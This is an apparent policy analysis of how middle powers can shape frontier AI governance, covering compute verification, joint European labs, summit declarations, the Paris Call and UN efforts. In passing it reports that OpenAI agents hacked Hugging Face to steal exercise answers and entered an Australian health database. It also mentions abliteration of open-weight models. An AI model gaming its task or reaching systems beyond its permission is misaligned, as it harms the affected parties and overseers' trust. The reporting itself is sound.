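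India has asked for a different kind of access from Britain's. In July 2026 Krishnan, of the IT ministry, said that India wanted Anthropic's model in order to "stress-test our systems", according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). This would help India find flaws in its own software, but Anthropic wouldn't learn much about flaws in the model. If India offered to test the model's safeguards in Indian languages, the company would get something in return.

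### Tran's argument for brokers

Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that some middle powers could do more than test models for their developers. She starts from the fact that nobody fully understands how a large AI model reaches its answers. The usual methods of explaining an answer work backwards from it and can contradict one another. Governments therefore rely on procedures such as audits and certificates, much as drug regulators approve medicines based on trials without knowing exactly how the medicines work.

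Whoever runs trusted procedures for testing models and verifying claims gains power. The United States and China can't credibly check each other's claims about AI, so a technically capable state with ties to both could certify those claims and mediate between the two governments. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and compares three of them.

South Korea delays and hedges, because it is an American ally but sold more than half of its chip exports to China in 2024. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, South Korea obtained waivers for the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix. It influenced US policy through its weight in the memory market rather than by certifying anything, and the influence didn't last. In August 2025 the US government announced that it would end the waivers, and it later replaced them with permits that last a year.

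Singapore cooperates with each power on selected subjects. It published a model framework for AI governance in 2019, which industry groups have used as a template, and it led much of the Network's joint testing. It also brought American and Chinese researchers together in 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research, and planned a second meeting for 2026, according to *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. This is the closest any of the three comes to brokering between the superpowers. But the researchers spoke only for themselves, and neither government has publicly changed a policy because of their agreement.

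India tries to change what governments discuss about AI. Tran credits its 2023 G20 presidency with moving the language of AI diplomacy from caution toward development and inclusion, and expected the 2026 summit to continue this. The summit did, but the change was in what governments declared. Many developing countries already wanted this language, so India may have mostly given them a good opportunity to ask for it.

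None of the three cases shows a middle power checking one superpower's AI on behalf of the other, which is the most interesting role in the theory. Tran doesn't offer a full causal theory or assume that a central position leads directly to leverage. Her cases show that these countries are well placed, and the Korean one shows some influence over chips, but none shows influence over how anyone develops frontier AI.

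The argument itself also presents a difficulty, because if nobody can see inside a model, a Singaporean auditor can't either. A certificate could confirm that a developer ran certain tests, but a superpower that feared a hidden military capability would want to know much more.

### Checking an agreement between the superpowers

Verifying how much computing each side uses would be easier than verifying what its models can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this to nuclear inspections. Huge data centers are hard to hide, and many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has at least six manufacturers. Belfield assumes that the best models will keep needing more computing, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if they didn't.

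A neutral verifier of an American-Chinese agreement would need at least:

- a limit it can measure, such as a maximum number of operations for one training run
- a complete list of advanced chips and large data centers in both countries
- the right to visit these places at short notice
- a way to check chips without seeing the models or customers' data
- inspectors and equipment that both governments trust
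- permission to report a violation even if one government objects.

In one method Belfield describes, an inspector sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a secret training run. The inspector learns nothing about the content of the chips' work.

Suppose a country has declared a million chips, each about as fast as an Nvidia H100, and secretly starts a forbidden training run of 10²⁶ operations. To finish within 100 days, it needs about 29,000 chips, or 2.9% of the total. If inspectors check 100 random chips while it runs, the chance that they miss all of the forbidden ones is 0.971¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A small number of checks would therefore probably catch the cheating, provided that the inspectors can tell forbidden training from permitted work. But if the 29,000 chips are in a building that the government never declared, checking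 the declared chips won't find them. Making a complete list of chips is therefore the hardest part. TSMC's records would help with chips made in Taiwan, but for chips made in China the verifier would need Chinese records.

Belfield suggests that an international agency could grow out of the network of institutes, which includes the United States but not China. The individual candidates have a similar problem. Tran's three swing states, South Korea, Singapore and India, all signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, and India also has a border dispute with China. Beijing would probably insist on mixed teams and a right to reject individual inspectors, as states already can under the nuclear inspection system.

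The superpowers may also prefer to do without a third party. In the mid-1980s India, Sweden, Mexico, Argentina, Greece and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Reagan administration, which wanted to continue testing, turned them down. In 1987 the two superpowers signed a treaty on medium-range missiles under which each sent its own inspectors to the other's sites.

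In the 1980s, the US government did not want the agreement that India and its partners sought, and no verifier can make a government want one. But a government that does want an agreement may not be able to wait years for someone to invent the inspections. Singapore or an EU country could start testing the chip checks now in data centers on its own territory, many of which belong to American companies, and invite American and Chinese engineers to try to cheat.

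## Building frontier models together

A country that tests other people's models depends on the developers for access. Some researchers therefore want democratic middle powers to train their own frontier model, and seven European states started a small version of this in December 2026.

### Would their own model give them a say?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that states could become "rule-makers" by building a frontier model together. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and K. VijayRaghavan, a former scientific adviser to the Indian government, are among its co-authors. The paper argues that states without a frontier model either depend on American or Chinese AI or fall behind by avoiding it. Members of a joint project could bargain harder because they could manage without American or Chinese models, and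 they could show that carefully developed models can perform well. The project might also attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of the big companies, which would then have to behave better to keep their staff.

The main objection is that another competitor could make everyone less careful. In a mathematical model from 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that adding teams to a race can increase the danger, especially if cutting corners helps a team more than skill does. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead and could spend all six on extra safety work without being overtaken. A joint laboratory three months behind the leader would halve that time. A laboratory a year behind would not reduce it, but the leader would have little reason to listen to the laboratory's owners. A better joint model might therefore bring its owners more influence, but it could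 also worsen the race.

I think this objection matters less than it would have if one company were far ahead.

The leading American models are nearly equal in capability, so their developers already have little time to spare. A fourth competitor would reduce that time by less than the second and third did.

### What $500 billion would buy

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, worked out what it would cost to reach the frontier. He wrote the essay just after the June cut-off, and says readers can treat it either as a plan or as proof that the idea is hopeless. His items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion over four years:

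| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in data centers | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep voters on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computing until the data centers open | 25 |
| Buying the useful parts of companies such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Electricity, power plants and grid connections | 13 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

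Some of the smaller figures are doubtful. The 150 senior researchers would cost $3–5 billion at the salaries Leicht gives, not the $10 billion he allows. His $3 billion for electricity would not run data centers of this size (5–6 gigawatts) for even one year at typical industrial prices. Neither error changes the overall estimate much, because more than half the money goes to chips and the buildings that hold them.

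Leicht thinks the most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia, whose combined GDP is about $25 trillion a year. The project would cost them 0.5% of GDP annually, a seventh of what NATO members have promised to spend on core defense by 2035. If Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, the share would fall to about 0.35%, but he doubts they would risk their ties with Washington. India isn't on his list. Half a percent of its GDP is about $20 billion a year, nearly twenty times what its cabinet approved for the whole five-year IndiaAI Mission.

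The governments would own the company at first and could sell part of it later. Its leaders would run it like an American AI developer, and each government would appoint a senior official to tell them what the political limits are. Leicht expects a frontier model within about two years if all goes well.

He doesn't expect any of this to happen. In a June 2026 interview, he told Reed that probably no treasury would happily buy its share, since the project has no clear customers and Washington could disrupt it. He also expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would put it close to $600 billion by now.

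### Cheaper proposals

Other plans have much lower cost estimates, mainly because the estimates cover different things. Abecassis and colleagues expect the largest single computing cluster to cost about $21 billion in 2028, and the largest training run $6.6 billion. Leicht's hardware costs about fourteen times as much as that cluster because he includes the experiments before the main run, the training after it, and the coding agents that do much of a laboratory's work. Abecassis and colleagues also hope new methods would let the project spend less than American companies do.

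So far the evidence favors Leicht, at least if the aim is to match the best models. Meta and xAI have spent far more than $21 billion without staying at the frontier, and xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic. Talent may not make up the difference. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who left for California long ago and may not want to return.

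The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, which the EU, its member states and companies would share. It would be a Joint Undertaking, a public-private body under EU law. According to the think tank's *CERN for AI*, the staff would work in one place and use one to five computing centers, and non-EU democracies could take part.

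Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends a shared open model "one or two steps behind the frontier", to keep the market competitive rather than to win. Leicht replies that such a model is useless in the case that matters, when Washington withholds the best models, because followers can't learn from them. If Washington doesn't withhold them, Leicht argues, importing them is cheaper. This leaves out the intermediate case of a short cut-off like the one in June, when even a year-old model would be valuable to a hospital.

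### Modular sovereignty

Brookings recommends pooling only what needs scale, an approach it calls "modular sovereignty". Members would share large training runs, some basic research, computing, testing and carefully controlled data. Each country and its companies would then build their own applications on the shared models and decide how to use them. For example, a Japanese and a German carmaker could improve the same robot model without showing each other their factory data. Each would train the model at its own site and send back only the changes to it.

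Brookings suggests starting with AI for robots, power grids, hospitals and railways, where American companies are less dominant and buyers may reject Chinese equipment on security grounds. China is already strong in this field and accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024.

This version would also be expensive. Brookings expects it to need several hundred billion dollars, compared with the tens of billions that existing European and national programs could plausibly provide. Brookings suggests joint EU bonds, but a new source of EU revenue to repay them would need the agreement of all 27 members. Its better idea is to use money that governments already spend. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1% of this to jointly developed systems would provide €20 billion in annual orders. Suppliers could borrow against those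 orders, as Airbus did with its first aircraft.

Countries that contributed more would get more rights to use the results, and large spending decisions would need a supermajority. Brookings leaves open whether a single company should own the shared models.

### The laboratory Europe has started

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). It will be a non-profit laboratory that combines public computing time with €800 million from private partners over five years (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion, presumably including the value of the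 computing, and reports that work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

The private money comes to €160 million a year. At the salaries Leicht gives, about 30 senior researchers would use up all of it. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French press report, says the laboratory will get 100 million GPU hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running nonstop. If they were all Nvidia H100s at typical efficiency, they could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. That is enough for one training run above California's threshold for a frontier model, with little left for experiments. Leicht's 3 million chips could do the same work in about 13 hours.

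EFAI therefore can't compete with OpenAI by doing the same things on a smaller budget, and its founders don't seem to be planning that. According to Le Fil IA, it will study new designs such as models of the physical world.

The table compares the plans:

| Plan | Who pays | Who owns the model | Where the chips come from | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht | Mostly governments | Governments at first | Nvidia | The company's leaders, within political limits |
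| Abecassis and colleagues | Members, in money, computing, data or staff | Members, under an agreed license | Mostly American companies | The founding members |
| Brookings | Governments and companies | Contributors share the rights | American companies, plus some Japanese and Korean chips | Left open |
| Centre for Future Generations | The EU, its members and companies | Probably the joint EU body | Probably American companies | The joint body, with openness "where responsible" |
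| EFAI | Companies, with public computing time | Probably the non-profit laboratory | Public supercomputers with American chips | Not yet clear, though it plans open research |

The last column matters most for norms. A laboratory run by several governments could require outside testing before every release, but its members could disagree for months about whether a model had passed.

### What Europe, Japan and South Korea already have

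The EU's largest program builds data centers rather than models. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", to be funded with up to €10 billion in public money, about half of it from the EU budget, and at least €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of this was committed at that point. Brookings concludes that the public commitment has shrunk, because in early 2025 the EU had spoken of €20 billion for the gigafactories.

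At Leicht's price, the full €30 billion would buy about 360,000 chips, an eighth of what he thinks one frontier developer needs. Businesses, universities and public bodies will share them, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", and Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public money as guaranteed demand for the operators. Customers will own whatever they train at a gigafactory and decide when to release it.

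Europe also has a smaller joint project that does train models. OpenEuroLLM (2025) received over 10 million GPU hours on four public supercomputers, a tenth of EFAI's reported annual allowance.

Mistral is a private company, and ASML has been its largest shareholder since 2025. It has expanded into renting out computing in Europe and hosting other companies' models. Brookings sees this as a sign of how hard it is for a European developer to survive alone. The expansion may be good business, but it suggests that Mistral doesn't expect to earn enough from its own models to support itself.

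In Japan, 44 companies and organizations have invested in Noetra, which the government's technology agency selected to develop models for robots and other machines. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. It aims to have a model that handles several kinds of data around fiscal year 2028 and one designed for robots around 2030.

South Korea makes its developers compete for public support. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, because its model reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen. This strict reading of sovereignty removed one of the strongest competitors. In August 2026 the best model left in the competition scored about three quarters as high as the leading American ones. The larger program planned for 2027 would cost less than 1% of Leicht's total.

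Comparable figures are harder to give for the others, because Noetra has no finished model and Leicht says only that neither Mistral nor Cohere has come close to the frontier.

### American chips and coding agents

All of these programs need American chips, and the US government could stop their export much as it restricted Fable 5. An export ban would take longer to have an effect, because installed chips would keep working. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of leading clusters grows by a factor of 1.9 each year. If a joint laboratory matched the leader and then lost access to new chips, its hardware would have cost about half as much as the leader's after one year and just over a quarter as much after two.

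Leicht suggests that members threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if Washington blocks the chips. He thinks this could work better than earlier attempts to use chokepoints, because members would only ask the United States to keep selling them something. Nvidia would also want the sales to continue, and it has influence in Washington. But the threat would have to remain believable for years, including after the project started to succeed and worry American intelligence agencies.

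The blogger guywj replies in *The Future's Not Set* that a coalition strong enough to make this threat should first use it to get access to American models. If that worked, members would save $500 billion, and if it failed, they could still build their own models. This order makes sense for a government that doubts the frontier will matter so much. For one that is sure it will, the delay is a serious drawback, and the first round of threats would give Washington time to prepare for the second.

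The project would also need American AI to build its own models, since coding agents now do much of the work at frontier developers. Without good agents, even excellent researchers would fall further behind every month. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing competing ones.

In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) considers complete self-reliance unachievable and would prefer countries to combine the parts of the supply chain they are already good at. None of the joint plans would achieve self-reliance. They would replace dependence on a model that Washington can switch off within hours with dependence on chips, where a cutoff would take a year or two to do harm.

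### Sites, champions and time

Sharing the money creates another problem, because each government wants the jobs and data centers at home. Brookings reports that EU members still compete over where to put the computing, whose national champion will lead and who will pay. Governments can agree on seven gigafactories more easily than on one, but a single large site would be better for training a very large model. Leicht would spread the project over several cities for political reasons. He would also have it take over teams from companies such as Mistral without keeping those companies' structures, which a French president might find hard to accept.

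Eight companies, including Mistral, ASML, Siemens and SAP, promised joint AI projects in Paris in December. One of the plans is a privately funded center that would design its first chips by 2028. Kitson (2026), in *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap*, reports that the companies haven't settled how to pay for the projects. President Macron nevertheless said that Europe could "win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

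Airbus is the usual example of how European countries can overcome such rivalry. One company was responsible for delivering the aircraft, and airlines had ordered them. Brookings contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years working on standards but did not produce a competitor to the American companies. But Airbus began in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003, and a frontier model may be out of date within months, while an airliner design can sell for decades.

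The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data center a year late costs more than $500 million over the center's lifetime. At that rate, a one-year dispute over sites would cost Leicht's project about $27 billion. The first gigafactories should open around mid-2028, more than three years after the EU announced them.

### Influence from behind the frontier

A model can change what frontier developers do without being the best. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that was somewhat behind OpenAI's best but showed users its full reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI began to show more of its own models' reasoning. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed a different approach to open models. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019.

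DeepSeek's R1 influenced OpenAI, which changed what it disclosed and released in response. R1 was cheap, only months behind OpenAI's models, and offered something customers could see. But a European model whose only advantage was safety would put less pressure on OpenAI, because users can't easily see whether a developer tested its model for help with biological weapons. Such a model might do better with banks and hospitals, which have to answer for their software's mistakes. There is no comparable sign that Mistral's models or the Korean ones have changed how an American developer tests or releases a model.

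Owning an AI developer can also make governments less willing to regulate. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, partly to protect Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. They mostly lost, but governments that had invested $500 billion in a joint developer would fight much harder to protect it. Their own regulator would also have to decide whether to delay the developer's first product.

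A small laboratory could instead influence developers through its research. In 2021 researchers in Munich and Heidelberg published latent diffusion, a way to generate images with much less computing power, and OpenAI later built on it for its video model Sora. Leicht considers the search for new designs unlikely to succeed, because companies with more chips will probably find them first. He may be right about designs that make AI more capable, but companies have less reason to look for designs that make it easier to monitor. EFAI could try many of those with 11,400 chips.

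## Summits, declarations and the United Nations

Governments have held four international AI summits since 2023, and hardly anything they signed there is enforceable. But a declaration can still change what developers do if it leads to something that is costly to ignore. This usually takes four steps:

1. Companies or governments publish a commitment, preferably with a deadline.
2. Developers write policies to meet it.
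3. A law or a regulator's code refers to those policies or requires similar ones.
4. A developer that departs from its policy risks a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of customers.

Most declarations never get past the first step.

### How a promise made in Seoul reached California law

The best example of the whole process began at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks (plans for handling severe risks) by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies made the same promise later.

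The second step is well documented. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so it didn't prompt those. But Meta published its first framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and Microsoft, Amazon and several others followed within days. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all referred to the promise they had made in Seoul. They might eventually have published something because their rivals had, but it is unlikely that they would all have done so in the same ten days. Britain and South Korea, which organized the Seoul summit together, therefore probably changed what several large developers disclosed.

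By the end of 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had found the promised frameworks from only 12 of the 20 companies. Mistral, IBM, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among the other eight, and nobody penalized them.

The evidence for the third step is mixed. At the start of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that some did not report consistently enough. The law's text therefore documents a link to the companies' policies but not to Seoul, and the legislators might have written the same law if only the three early frameworks had existed. The EU's Code of Practice also requires a framework. Many of the companies that signed it already had one, which probably made signing easier.

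The fourth step is still mostly theoretical. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine developers that break their own frameworks, and the EU has had its powers since August, but neither appears to have fined anyone for this.

The most ambitious part of the Seoul text, the promise not to build or release a model that is too risky, has also weakened. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it lets them loosen that framework as long as they publish the new version and give their reasons.

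### From Bletchley to Paris

The summits themselves moved away from severe risks within a year and a half:

| Summit | Who signed the main texts | United States | China | Place of severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | Signed both | Signed neither | One of three goals |
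| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Refused | Signed | Brief mention |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organizations at first | Signed | Signed | None |

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models (quoted in Natorski 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). They also asked Yoshua Bengio to lead an international scientific report on the risks, and about 100 experts published its first full edition in January 2025.

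In Seoul the leaders gave innovation and inclusivity the same weight as safety, but their ministers promised to define, before the next summit, the point at which a model's risks become severe. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the resulting statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu signed the company commitments. Several companies did what they had promised to do by February 2025, but the governments arrived in Paris without agreed thresholds.

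Macron and Modi co-chaired the French meeting, called the AI Action Summit, where Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. The final declaration was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and safety appeared mainly as one item in a long list of desirable qualities. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the audience that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain both refused to sign. Washington thought the text went too far on risks and inclusivity, according to Tamarovich, who studies AI policy at HSE University in Moscow. Britain complained that the text did too little about national security and global governance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity.

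Tamarovich attributes the change of subject to a new pragmatism, in which governments that had worried about existential risks in 2023 now mostly wanted to know who would put AI to use fastest. That is part of the explanation, but each host also chose the agenda, and France and India both had AI industries to promote. The American position depended at least as much on who was president. The United States signed both the strongest text on severe risks, in Bletchley, and the weakest, in New Delhi, so a host can't predict from the wording alone whether it will sign.

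### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron tried again with a smaller group. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, as well as the American treasury secretary and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. About 50 people took part, many of them by video.

The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories. The companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026),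 published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The declaration is open to new signatories, which may explain the additions. If the longer list is right, every national leader at the meeting signed.

In the Dutch government's copy of the text, the developers' most interesting promise is to make sure they can turn off any model they run, including models still in training or used only by their own staff. This covers some of the research and testing that the AI Act may exclude. But a developer can already turn off its own computers, and the declaration doesn't specify when it should. Developers also can't turn off open-weight models that people have downloaded. They only "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, which means editing such a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

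The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways consistent with their existing practices. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, and it could probably do the same again without breaking this promise.

On incident alerts, the signatories recognize the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing information about serious ones quickly, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This wording is remarkably cautious, given that the signatories included both OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked four months earlier.

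Other promises are easier to check. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. By the end of 2027, anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists and whether OpenAI has contributed to it.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. It also has no deadlines. The Seoul commitments were just as unenforceable and still had an effect, but they required companies to produce a particular document by a particular date, and the date seems to have mattered a lot. The signatories of the Paris Call could easily add a deadline by asking for the first published results before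 the next AI summit, in 2027. Britain, which chairs the G20 that year, wants to raise the subject of international AI norms there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). So far no developer appears to have said publicly that it changed anything because of the Paris Call.

The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Among the companies, Google's absence is the most serious, because it is a frontier developer and had signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code. Germany, South Korea and the EU itself are also missing from both lists.

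So is India, which wasn't among the participants. It is unclear whether Macron invited Modi. At an event the two opened together in Nice in June 2026, Macron had spoken of their countries' shared ambition of "a reliable, open, and safe AI", according to Paris Guardian's *Shared ambition of reliable, open, safe AI* (2026). By signing, India would have supported outside testing and shutdown mechanisms, neither of which it requires at home.

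Natorski argues that states still make the important decisions in AI diplomacy, even when companies take part. States do call the meetings and decide who may sign, but they have less control over the content, since the Paris Call ties outside testing to what developers already do, and California's legislators took the idea of a safety framework from the industry.

### The G7, the Council of Europe and the UN

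The G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan started in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a standard set of questions about how they follow it. About 20 organizations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. This slightly changed what developers disclose and made them easier to compare. But nobody verifies the answers, and the companies mostly described what they were already doing.

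The G7 also gives middle powers direct access to the people who run these companies. At the summit in Évian, France, the leaders met with frontier AI executives, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The session took place on 17 June 2026, five days after Washington's order against Anthropic.

Unlike the others, the Council of Europe's convention on AI is binding. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it when it opened for signature in September 2024. But it binds governments, which can either apply its rules directly to private companies or take other measures. The convention would affect American developers only if the United States ratified it and passed a law implementing it, which is unlikely under the present administration.

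In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An advisory group had proposed both in 2024. The day before the dialogue's official launch that September, the United States told the Security Council that it opposed all multilateral governance of AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July and brought together all 193 member states.

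So far the panel has mainly influenced what governments know and discuss. In September it published an account of the Hugging Face hack as leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. AI came up in 128 of the session's 194 speeches, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the panel can't inspect developers, so it depends largely on what companies, victims and outside researchers reveal.

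On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet that deadline.

China has its own venue, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it founded with 28 other countries in July 2026, a year after its premier, Li Qiang, proposed such a body in Shanghai. Members may get help with training, computing or Chinese models, and some will probably adopt Chinese ideas about regulation. In principle they could also ask Chinese developers to test open-weight models more carefully before release. There is no public sign that they have, and members that rely on China for their AI would find it hard to insist.

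### Does it take a crisis?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* warned in March 2026 that rapid progress toward global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. Events the following summer partly tested this claim.

In September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting about frontier AI. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, says he did so because of the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. He writes that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercise they were working on. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

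The executives who spoke to the Council asked for more international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI said "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests and a way to notify other countries of serious incidents. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

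France urged governments to write common rules within the UN, and China called for closer cooperation, but the United States and Russia were less enthusiastic. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

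Three days later the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents, which they had agreed on at their own summit in Washington. They planned a first dialogue for November (Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Nothing published suggests that the French meeting caused the agreement, though it may have drawn attention to the subject.

The incidents changed the agenda within weeks and probably made the Paris Call possible, but they produced no global rule that binds a developer. A supporter of the crisis argument could reasonably reply that the incidents were too mild, since nobody died and most people hardly noticed. But this reply makes the argument hard to test, because any crisis that doesn't lead to rules can be called too small.

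Older cases suggest that a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for international agreement. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported a hole in it and before many people had suffered visible harm. COVID-19 killed millions, yet governments took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement, and the United States stayed out of it.

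Chernobyl is the more useful comparison. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that requires them to warn one another of nuclear accidents that could cross borders. They moved quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published voluntary guidelines on the subject. They did not adopt a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994. AI may be following the same pattern, since the two superpowers quickly agreed to talk about incidents but not to limit what developers build.

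If so, middle powers can help by drafting a text before the next crisis that others could adopt quickly. They have plenty of ideas to draw on, since Natorski cites a 2023 study that mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions. But governments still haven't agreed on how quickly a developer must report an AI incident, or on a common definition of one, which Bengio asked the Security Council for.

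A crisis could also make global rules less likely. In June 2026 Washington responded to a security scare by cutting off foreigners' access to frontier AI within days, without consulting its allies. After a much worse incident, it might withhold the best American models from other countries for years, and governments in Delhi and Paris would be too busy asking for access to insist on common rules.

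## Aligning rules and technical standards

Governments that want a text ready for the next crisis could start from the rules they already have. These rules differ a lot. The same AI model can face legal duties in the EU, a draft rule in South Korea and official advice in Japan.

### What twenty jurisdictions require

The most detailed comparison is the August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues, which covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, from Japan and Brazil to Kenya and Peru. Five researchers read laws, guidelines, national strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, and looked for provisions in four areas:

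- risk assessment, meaning duties to assess whether AI could seriously harm a whole sector or society
- evaluation, which includes testing a model and checking claims about it
- prohibitions, and arrangements for noticing when someone breaks them
- reports of serious incidents, such as deaths or grave damage to property.

The researchers included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it addressed risks specific to such models, and 101 documents qualified. They usually made one record for each section of a document, and coded its legal form separately from the force of its wording, since a guideline can use "must" without being law. Anthropic's Claude helped find and code most of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against the original. They recorded 382 provisions and 205 completed searches that found nothing.

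They left out defense and national security, where many rules are secret. They also left out court rulings and voluntary company commitments, including those made in Seoul.

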